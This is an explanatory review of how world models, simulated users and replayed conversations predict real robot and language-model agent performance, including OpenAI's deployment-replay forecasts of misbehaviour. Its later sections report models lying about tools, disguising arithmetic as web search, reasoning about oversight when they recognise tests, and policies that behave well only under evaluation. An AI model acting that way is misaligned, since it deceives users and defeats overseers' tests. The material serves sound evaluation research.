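A third comparison with real robots, in Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Physical Canvas*, uses a world model that predicts the readings of fingertip touch sensors as well as camera images. The team ran three policies on four tasks, such as placing a test tube and unscrewing a bottle cap. One version of the model had an added training objective that penalised generated images if they showed a different task outcome from the real recording. This raised the average correlation over the four tasks from 0.602 to 0.885.

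Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSim*, report even closer agreement, but with a simulator rather than real robots. They ran eight versions of a policy from the same 300 starting states, once in their world model and once in LIBERO, a physics simulator. The success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3 to 85.0 per cent. PrimeSim ranked all eight versions in the same order as LIBERO, with a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a mean absolute error of 2.8 percentage points. A world model can therefore imitate LIBERO closely, but a tester who wants to predict a real robot's performance also has to know LIBERO's own error, which may add to PrimeSim's.

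The same experiment included a comparison model, a general video generator that its developers had adapted to the LIBERO tasks. Its correlation was 0.91, but it underrated the three strongest policies. They succeeded in 79.0, 82.0 and 85.0 per cent of the LIBERO runs, while the comparison model scored them at about 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7, which placed the best policy last of the three. Davies and colleagues point out that such a model is of limited use for selecting the best version of a policy, the task for which developers most need it.

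### How much a few policies can show

The correlation of 0.983 for HF-WM is an estimate from six points. Statisticians usually calculate an approximate confidence interval for a correlation r with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ · ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(K − 3) for K policies. With r = 0.983 and K = 6, z is 2.38 and its standard error is 0.58. The 95 per cent interval for z is then 1.25 to 3.51, and converting the ends back into correlations gives 0.85 to 0.998.

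If real success rates vary between policies with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a straight line fitted to the simulated scores predicts a policy's real success rate with a typical error of 20 · √(1 − r²) points. This error is 3.7 points at the estimated correlation of 0.983, but it would be 10.5 points at the lower end of the interval (0.85) and 1.3 points at the upper end (0.998).

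| World model | Compared with | Policies | Actions in the simulation | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | Real robots | 6 | Replayed | 0.983 | 0.85 to 0.998 |
| PlayWorld | Real robots | 18 | Policy responds | 0.877 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Physical Canvas | Real robots | 3 per task | Policy responds | 0.885 (average) | None |
| PrimeSim | LIBERO | 8 | Policy responds | 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
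| PrimeSim's comparison model | LIBERO | 8 | Policy responds | 0.91 | 0.57 to 0.98 |

These intervals are only a rough guide because they assume that the policies are a random sample from a population with normally distributed scores. In practice, researchers pick policies because they are available or because they differ from one another.

The formula gives no interval for Physical Canvas, because the correlation is based on three policies, which makes K − 3 zero. Xing and colleagues plot nine points for each task, but these are three batches of 20 scenes for each policy. Treating them as nine policies would suggest an interval of about 0.54 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.885. One policy in the paper also had a real success rate of zero on two of the tasks before further training, and a world model needs little accuracy to distinguish such a policy from one that succeeds half the time.

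More generally, the correlation between simulated and real success rates depends on how much the policies differ. If a simulator's errors have a standard deviation of five points and the real success rates have one of 20 points, the expected correlation is 20/√(20² + 5²) = 0.97. For successive versions of one policy, whose real success rates have a standard deviation of three points, it is 3/√(3² + 5²) = 0.51, although the simulator is equally accurate. Davies and colleagues deliberately chose policies of clearly different competence, and Yin and colleagues created such differences through the training data. Their correlations are therefore weak evidence that either model could tell two good policies apart.

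A correlation can also understate a simulator's accuracy, because the real success rates are themselves estimates. With 20 real trials, the estimate of a success rate of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11. Suppose the 18 policies in the PlayWorld test had true success rates with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. With 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy, even a perfect simulator would then reach a correlation of only about 0.9, close to PlayWorld's 0.877. HF-WM had 90 matched sessions per policy, so its higher correlation of 0.983 does not show that it is the better model.

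### Failed grasps that succeed in the video

Recordings of robots consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so world models are trained on few missed grasps and dropped objects. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical result, in which the gripper misses an object but the object rises with it anyway. Yin and colleagues call this "hallucinated success", and it was the most common error of the comparison models they trained on human-collected data.

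These false completions raise every policy's score but may not lower the correlation. Suppose a world model turns 40 per cent of failed trials into successes. A policy with a real success rate of s then scores s + 0.4 · (1 − s), so policies with real rates of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 score 0.58, 0.70 and 0.82. The Pearson correlation is exactly 1, although the average error is 0.20.

A world model can rank policies in the wrong order if they fail in different ways. One policy might succeed in 60 per cent of real trials and narrowly miss the object in the rest. If the world model turns half of these misses into successes, the policy scores 80 per cent. Another might succeed in 70 per cent of real trials and stand still in the rest. It has no near misses for the model to turn into successes, so it scores 70 per cent. A developer who relied on these scores would choose the first policy, even though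 it succeeds less often in real trials.

Li and colleagues measured such errors by altering recorded movements so that the gripper ended up in a different place. They generated videos for 160 altered sequences from 54 tasks, and three people checked each video for implausible interactions. After ordinary training, their model produced these defects in 48.12 per cent of the videos. They then trained it further on altered movements, rewarding videos without visible defects, and the resulting model, DreamTrue, had a rate of 6.25 per cent. Four other models had rates between 7.50 and 54.38 per cent, and the best of them produced only two more defective videos than DreamTrue.

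General measures of video quality hardly reflected this improvement. On recorded movements, three standard measures of similarity to the real video improved slightly, while a score that combines 15 quality measures fell from 72.84 to 72.51. For Physical Canvas, outcome training improved the agreement with real success rates but made two standard measures of image similarity worse and others better. A tester therefore can't use realistic images as evidence of correct outcomes.

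A person can check a generated video for visible defects, such as a floating object, without real trials of the altered movements. Because the check doesn't compare the video with real trials, it can't establish that the predicted outcome is correct. For example, a video of a gripper dropping a cup can look plausible even if the real gripper would have held it.

Tu and colleagues, who also trained HF-WM on altered movements, compared generated videos with 100 successful and 100 failed real executions. They used a separate network to infer the robot's actions from each generated video, then measured how far these were from the commanded actions. The error was 60 per cent larger in failed executions than in successful ones for an earlier model, OSCAR, but about 2 per cent larger for HF-WM. This is evidence that HF-WM follows the robot's movements equally well in both cases, but the measure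 does not cover what happens to the objects.

Ma and colleagues compare outcomes directly. Their benchmark, WMBench, covers eight tasks and pairs real trials with generated ones in which the policy responds to the generated images. Three people independently score each generated trial from 0 to 3. A trial scores 2 or 3 if its outcome matches the real one and 0 or 1 if it does not, with the higher score in each case going to more realistic videos.

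An average of these scores can hide how often a model predicts the right outcome, which is what a tester most needs to know. A model that scores 2 in every trial is always right, while one that scores 3 in half of the trials and 1 in the others is right only half the time, yet both average 2. The share of trials with a score of at least 2 distinguishes them.

The study behind the benchmark used 324,000 generated video segments, or roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete trials at about 20 to 30 segments each. Ma and colleagues concluded that following the robot's actions consistently over a long run matters more than the realism of individual frames. Their own model, GigaWorld-1, scored 14.9 per cent higher than strong competitors on their main measure of agreement with real outcomes.

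Even a perfect world model would not match the outcome of every real trial. If a policy succeeds in 70 per cent of real trials from the same starting position, and chance determines which ones, two such trials have the same outcome only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Comparing how often each type of failure occurs in the model and on the robot can then be more useful. Yin and colleagues did this for several of their policies and found that the proportions in PlayWorld broadly matched those on the real robot. Such a model could help engineers learn which failures are common, even if it can't predict whether a particular trial will fail.

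### Replayed actions and policies that respond

In deployment, a policy chooses each action after observing the results of earlier ones. HF-WM's evaluation instead replays the actions that the policy took on the real robot. This makes the task easier in two ways. If an object slipped and the policy reached for it again, the recorded second reach is evidence that the first grasp failed. The generated images also don't have to be good enough for a policy to act on.

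The replay is probably part of the reason HF-WM's average error is small. If a policy's success rate is between 0.2 and 0.8, two independent sets of 90 real trials of that policy would typically differ by about five or six points by chance. HF-WM's error of 2.41 points is smaller than that, which is plausible if the simulated outcomes depend on the same starting images and actions as the real ones.

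Replay can also make a world model look worse than it is. If a generated object ends up two centimetres to the left of the real one, the replayed gripper may close on empty air, whereas a policy responding to the generated scene might have adjusted its grip. The more important limitation is that the team must first run the policy on the real robot to obtain the actions, which already gives them the real success rate. Replay can therefore be used to test the world model, but it cannot replace real trials of a new policy.

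When the policy responds to generated images, errors feed back into the simulation and compound, as in other learned simulators. Within seconds, a bowl can turn into a shapeless blob. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to ordinary training, in which a world model predicts each short clip from real earlier images and never from its own imperfect output. PlayWorld generates one second of video at a time, so in a 20-second task it must continue from its own images 19 times.

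Training the world model on its own output, as both Bardhan and colleagues and Davies and colleagues do, reduces the growth of error during a run but does not eliminate it. Davies and colleagues tested PrimeSim on runs of 61 to 105 seconds, using recorded actions from a simulated data set. In the best version, the squared error of the images still grew about fourfold from the start of a run to its end.

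Distorted images can make a policy fail for a reason that does not exist in deployment. These failures lower the scores of strong policies most, because strong policies have more successes to lose. If distortion ruins 15 per cent of the trials that would otherwise succeed, a policy with a success rate of 0.85 loses about 13 percentage points and one at 0.30 loses 4.5. Such an effect may partly explain why PrimeSim's comparison model underrated the strongest policies.

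### Automated judges of success

A world model produces videos, and someone or something still has to decide which of them show a success. People can't watch every video if there are many thousands, so testers often use an automated judge. Suppose the judge counts a share α of the failures as successes and misses a share β of the successes. If the generated videos show a success rate of s, the reported rate is

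reported rate = (1 − β) · s + α · (1 − s)

With α = 0.10 and β = 0.05, policies with true rates of 0.30 and 0.80 have reported rates of 0.355 and 0.78. The judge reduces the difference between them from 50 to 42.5 percentage points but preserves their order, as long as its error rates are the same for both policies. A tester can correct the reported rate by having people label a sample of the videos, estimating α and β from these labels, and solving the equation for s.

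PrimeSim judged success with an image classifier applied to each frame separately. A run counted as a success if the classifier detected success in any frame, whereas LIBERO determined success from the exact state of the simulated objects. PrimeSim's rule makes false successes more likely in longer runs. If the classifier wrongly detected success in one frame out of 1,000, independently each time, 18 per cent of failed runs with 200 frames would count as successes. The real share would be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors probably coincide.

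General-purpose models can judge many tasks without special training, but their reliability varies. Yin and colleagues tried using vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to provide rewards for training policies inside PlayWorld. The models' false judgements often destabilised training, so the team used a simpler model of task progress instead. A policy trained on a faulty score may also learn to exploit its errors.

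For HF-WM, people labelled the real sessions and GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The difference of 2.41 points therefore combines the errors of the world model and the judge, which can cancel. A tester can estimate the judge's share by having it score videos of the real trials too. But the judge may make more mistakes on generated videos, where a gripper can be blurred or an object can change shape, so people also need to label some of those.

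## Simulated users and replayed conversations for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that can write replies and use software tools, for example to search a database or edit files. Its environment consists mostly of users' messages, tool responses and files. Testers rely mainly on two surrogates for this environment. In *user simulation*, another language model plays the user. In *replay*, the tester takes real conversations with an older model and has the new model write the next reply. A simulated user can respond to anything the agent does but may not behave like a person. Replay uses real users' messages, but those users were responding to the old model.

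### Customers played by a language model

τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for an airline and an online shop, uses simulated customers. Each task gives the customer a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and gives the agent a database, tools and company rules. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so the trials are paired and only the user differs.

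The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of the conversations with people. Most general-purpose simulators gave a higher success rate, up to 77.8 per cent, so the largest gap was 14.2 percentage points. Chance would typically move an average over 495 conversations by only two percentage points, which is too little to explain this gap, although the highest of many simulated rates is probably somewhat inflated by luck.

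Four of the 31 models were trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent succeeded less often with all four than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models having trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism. If a simulated customer forgets which item to return, the agent fails for a reason largely unrelated to its ability.

The general-purpose simulators were wordier and more polite than people. The table compares GPT-4o with the human participants.

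| Share of customer messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In the air purifier task, the participant typed fragments such as a name and postcode, couldn't identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, explained the request in full sentences and finished in three turns. When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the participant curtly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested another action.

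Such differences could inflate a success rate. Suppose the agent succeeds with 80 per cent of customers who state everything at the start and with 55 per cent of those who have to be asked. If 90 per cent of simulated customers state everything at the start but only 35 per cent of real ones do, the agent's overall success rate is 77.5 per cent in simulation and 63.8 per cent with real customers. Its success rate with each type of customer is the same in both environments, so reweighting the simulated customers to match the real mix would remove this gap. However, GPT-4o wrote so few short messages that each would need a weight of about 29.

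### An index of faithfulness

Zhou and colleagues summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in the *User-Sim Index*, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is the average score of several measured features. A feature with value M for the simulator and H for people scores 200 · min(M,H)/(M + H). GPT-4o's polite messages, for example, score 200 · 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match the participants' survey ratings.

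The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how much the agent's success rate with simulated users differs from its success rate with human users. The researchers sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty, take the absolute difference between the two rates in each group, and average the differences, weighting each group by its number of tasks. Because the differences are absolute, an overestimate on easy tasks cannot cancel an underestimate on hard ones.

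| Customer | USI | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other groups of people | 92.7 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 0.119 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 0.096 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of all 31 simulators, but ECE is more relevant than the index for estimating a success rate. GPT-5.1 scored higher than GPT-4o on the index, but its ECE was almost twice as large. GPT-4o's ECE of 0.096 was close to the 0.081 between groups of people, even though its messages looked very different from theirs.

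Zhou and colleagues tested whether prompting could make a simulator behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, they asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human 6 per cent, and ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. The researchers regard this as a small first experiment and don't rule out that better prompts could help.

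The results from human participants also only approximate deployment. The participants lived in the United States and were playing a role, not trying to recover their own money. An automated check also removed conversations in which they did not follow their instructions well enough, so real customers may be even less orderly. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulators and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The repeated tasks would supply the paired simulated and human results for a rectifier.

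### Rewards that disagree with customers

The participants also judged whether the agent had completed their task. They considered it successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench's program had scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those the program had scored 1.

These errors can nearly cancel in the average. If the program counted 63.6 per cent of conversations as successes, about 21 per cent of all conversations were successes according to the program but not the customer, and about 26 per cent were successes according to the customer but not the program. The customers' success rate would then be about 68 per cent, within five points of the program's, although the two disagreed on nearly half of the conversations.

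Both the program's reward and the customer's opinion can be wrong. The program can reject a valid alternative solution, and it gives the same score of 1 for a completed request and a correct refusal. A customer may be satisfied without noticing that the agent changed the wrong order. The reward is a poor measure of customer satisfaction, but for a company that wants correct records it may be a better measure than customers' opinions, apart from the known errors in some τ-bench tasks.

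Language models were not a reliable substitute for the survey either. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55 per cent of the scale and its overall performance by 18 per cent. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Replaying recorded conversations avoids the need to invent users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes *Deployment Simulation*, a replay method that OpenAI uses to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The method has five steps.

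1. The team draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one it keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it. The remaining part is the *prefix*.
2. The new model writes a reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. The team fixes a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
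5. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

Each prefix is a scenario in which the policy gives one reply. The evaluation estimates the rate of misbehaviour per reply rather than the success rate over a whole task.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying information and included only users who let it use their data to improve models. The sample left out business customers, programmers using the coding agent Codex, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

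GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies in 20 categories, such as hateful content, invented facts and false statements about tool results. The *multiplicative error* is the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the forecast rate and r₂ is the real rate. If the real rate is 10 cases per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 5 or 20 is wrong by a factor of 2. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5.

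### Better than difficult prompts, but not than last month's rate

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first, *Challenging Prompts*, is an existing OpenAI test made up of prompts that have previously caused misbehaviour. It covers nine categories of forbidden content, which gives 27 predictions over three releases of whether a rate would rise or fall. The second uses the previous model's rate of misbehaviour as the forecast for the new model.

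For rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 13 (54 per cent). The last two rows of the table exclude extremist content and use the paper's own list of predictions.

| Cases counted | Replay correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
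| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| Changes of at least 1.5 times, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All changes, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |

Most of the advantage comes from this one category. Challenging Prompts found no extremist replies from any of the models, so it wrongly predicted no change all three times. That is a real weakness of a narrow test, but replay's correct predictions are based on very few cases. For GPT-5.4, replay forecast a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which in a sample of 200,000 replies would mean roughly one flagged reply for the old model and two for the new one.

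The baseline that assumes nothing changes was harder to beat. The next table gives rates per 100,000 replies for some of the 20 categories in the GPT-5.4 study.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Replay forecast | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
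| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and the median multiplicative error, calculated from the published rates, was about 1.5 for both methods. A statistical test did not support the hypothesis that replay was more accurate (p = 0.66). Replay did better in the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where accuracy matters most for a release decision. It was closer in 8 of these and in 3 of the other 9, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

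The correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 across 60 pairs from three releases. Much of this correlation comes from the wide range of the rates, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. The same is true of correlations across robot policies of very different competence.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall, but the rate tripled. The researchers also cite this behaviour as evidence for the audit, because their retrospective audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have revealed it before release. Replay can therefore reveal that a behaviour exists and still give a very inaccurate estimate of how common it is.

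Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release, then improved their method and registered new ones about six weeks later, before looking at the real outcomes. The comparison with Challenging Prompts gave p = 0.13 for the original forecasts and p = 0.006 for the revised ones. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error that had weakened Challenging Prompts. Correcting it raised the revised forecasts' p-value to 0.047, a result they state is not confirmatory. The forecasts registered before release did not clearly outperform either simpler method.

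### Histories written by the old model

A prefix contains the old model's earlier replies, so replay never puts the new model in a situation that only its own behaviour would create. Suppose a new model tends to promise users that it will finish a report overnight. In deployment, users return in the morning and ask for the report, and the model must either admit that it did no work or invent an excuse. If the old model never made such promises, its conversations don't include users coming back to ask for a promised report.

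The corridor robot shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the old robot drove down the middle, where each step ends in a fall with probability 0.01. The new robot is just as safe in the middle, but after its first step it drifts towards a wall, where the probability of a fall is 0.03 per step. A tester who places the new robot at positions from the old robot's log and lets it take one step from each will measure a fall probability of 0.01. The tester would then estimate a success rate of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 for the ten-step crossing, but the real rate is 0.99 × 0.97⁹ = 0.753.

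Williams and colleagues measured two sources of error separately. After GPT-5.4's release, they ran it on prefixes from its own deployment and on prefixes from GPT-5.2. Comparing the two results shows the effect of the older histories, including any change in what users asked. Comparing the replay on GPT-5.4's own prefixes with its live rates shows the effect of an inaccurate replay environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its inaccuracy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the cause was a difference, which they say they have since fixed, between the software that generated the replayed replies and the live system.

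This is good evidence that old histories did little damage in ordinary chat when the two models were closely related. The researchers warn against extending this result to a model with substantially new abilities. An agent that takes hundreds of actions of its own also has far more chances to depart from the old model's path than a chatbot that answers one message.

Replay could continue for several turns if a simulated user answered the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that longer simulations did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That may be because the graders assess only one reply, or because most chats are short.

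### Changing users and rare harms

Users change even while the model stays the same. The rate of a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest drawing prefixes from the most recent weeks, which helps with gradual trends but not when a new feature attracts different users on the day of its release.

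Detecting rare harms requires a large sample. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If the sample contains no failures, the rate could still be three per million, and at that rate a service that writes 100 million replies a day would produce 300 failures daily.

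The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in GPT-5.4's live conversations, but this finding covers only behaviours with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000, and it assumes that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample of 700,000.

Williams and colleagues propose oversampling risky prefixes and weighting the results to correct for this. This would help with harms that some old prefixes can trigger. For other harms, they recommend adversarial tests, in which people or other models try to provoke failures.

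### How often models recognise a test

Testers also want to know whether replay looks like a test to the model, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as real use or a test. They also searched the tested model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and for *metagaming*, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task.

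| Measure | Live use | Replay | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.89–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.20–26.80% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87–76.03% | 0.84–29.06% |

Replay is much closer to live use than the traditional tests are. The comparison favours replay, though, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. The classifier was also asked to distinguish tests from real use. With a different question or some training, it might be able to distinguish replays from live conversations.

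The 26.80 per cent figure is an average over 15 very different tests of scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals). Reasoning about being in an alignment test appeared in 43.68 per cent of runs in one large test about sabotaging safety research, and in none of the runs in eight other tests. Rates also differ between models and on other tests. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* summarises a study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 3 to 6 per cent of runs on safety benchmarks included stated awareness of being tested.

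Rates of voiced evaluation awareness can be much higher for agents, even in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six OpenAI models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real Codex sessions. The models voiced awareness in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones. The low rates for ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence about coding agents.

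Rates of test recognition based on written reasoning may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

### Inventing the responses of tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. The new model may run a command the old one never ran, so the recording contains no response to it. Running the command on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleted files or leaked data.

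Williams and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.4, write the missing responses. They used about 120,000 recorded sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and their responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code and return the actual output.

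To measure realism, they showed a discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one in 11.6 per cent of cases when the simulator had none of the extra resources and in 49.5 per cent when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

This shows that GPT-5.4 could no longer tell the two apart. A more capable model might still notice an inconsistency, especially over hundreds of tool calls. In a more direct check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and found misbehaviour rates similar to the real ones. They also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but not the outcomes needed to test them.

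In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledged that inconsistent tool responses can reveal that a replay is artificial, even when the task comes from real use. It concluded that OpenAI must keep improving the simulation and checking its predictions against live behaviour.

### Public conversations and outside checks

Only developers have access to users' recent private conversations with their models, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older ChatGPT models. Its users received free access in return for agreeing to let their conversations be published. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

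The average multiplicative error was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Estimates based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the error for categories such as lying about tools rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

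In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, but the range for 95 per cent of the errors extends to a factor of about 11, so if the predicted rate is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100. The errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to agents' work as for the others. About two thirds of the conversations sampled from WildChat had at most two user messages.

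Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that both covered, the ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations. The researchers do not know whether this is because WildChat detects serious problems or because both rankings mostly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. Neither ranking used the other companies' private data, so their agreement is not evidence that the estimated rates are right.

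These comparisons between forecasts and live traffic all come from OpenAI, but work elsewhere has begun to use real conversations as a standard. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compares simulated customers with 1,000 real conversations from a customer-service system and finds that its simulator reproduces the order of four agent versions better than a baseline simulator. Four versions can be ordered in only 24 ways, so even an exact match would be modest evidence.

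*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses 50 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, donated by fellows of a research programme. An automated auditor receives instructions based on the first message of each session and tries to recreate the rest, and a judge compares the result with the original. Such donations give outsiders some access to agents' real work. The comparison measures how realistic a recreation looks, so it doesn't test whether the recreation predicts a rate of misbehaviour.

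Outsiders may soon be able to check more, because OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some internal models, data and monitoring systems, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo plans to publish two reports, one of them on evaluations and internal deployment. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but it may not redact findings merely because they are unfavourable.

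## Policies that can tell the surrogate from deployment

A policy can act only on what it observes. If its observations in the surrogate differ from those in deployment, its behaviour can differ too, even if the surrogate correctly reproduces the consequences of every action.

Suppose a learner driver takes every lesson on the examination route. Her instructor tells her to slow down at the school, the bend and the petrol station, so she slows at those landmarks out of habit and drives too fast on other streets. She does not intend to mislead anyone. Another learner can drive carefully anywhere but does so only on the examination route, because he wants the licence. The examiner, who never leaves the route, sees the same careful driving from both.

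*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "incidental awareness", or fragility, in which a policy behaves differently in tests out of habit, from "strategic dependence", in which it does so by calculation. Its formal results apply to both, because the two look the same within the tests. Any feature that is more common in tests than in deployment, such as a typical phrasing, can be enough of a cue, even if it doesn't identify a test with certainty. The distinction matters for the remedy, because training in conditions outside the tests would probably correct the habit but might not change a strategic policy that can already behave well in those conditions.

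The corridor robot can have the same fault. Suppose the simulator models the floor perfectly but always renders even lighting, while the real corridor has daylight. In training, daylight appeared only on rough floors, where speed was safe, so the policy drives slowly in even lighting and fast in daylight. In both environments, a slow step ends in a fall with probability 0.01 and a fast one with probability 0.03. The success rate is 0.904 in the simulator and 0.737 in deployment, the same gap as before, even though the simulator's dynamics are correct. A policy that ignored the lighting would have no gap. The developers could find the problem by adding daylight to the simulator, but only if they suspected that lighting mattered.

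### How indistinguishability limits the gap

If nobody can tell a policy's runs in the surrogate from its runs in deployment, its value should be about the same in both. The *total variation distance* makes this argument exact. For the two environments' trajectory distributions, it is

d = ½ · Σ |P_dep(τ) − P_sur(τ)|

where the sum runs over all trajectories τ that the policy could produce. The distance is one minus the overlap of the two distributions, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no trajectory in common.

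Let f(τ) be the outcome of a trajectory, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

gap = Σ (P_dep(τ) − P_sur(τ)) · f(τ)

This sum is largest when f is 1 for every trajectory that is more likely in deployment and 0 for all others. It then equals the total of the positive differences, which is d. By the same reasoning, the lowest possible value is −d, so the gap is at most d in either direction.

To learn about d, a tester can flip a coin, draw a trajectory from one environment or the other accordingly, and ask a *discriminator* where it came from. The discriminator can be a person or a program. The best possible one always names the environment in which that trajectory is more likely. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives its error rate as (1 − d)/2, so its accuracy is (1 + d)/2 and

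|gap| ≤ 2 · accuracy − 1

If the best discriminator is right 55 per cent of the time, the gap is at most 0.10.

In the original corridor, the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, so the robot is more likely to fall in deployment. The best discriminator therefore labels a run "deployment" if the robot falls and "simulator" if it crosses. It is right in 58.3 per cent of cases, so the gap can be at most 0.167, which is its true size.

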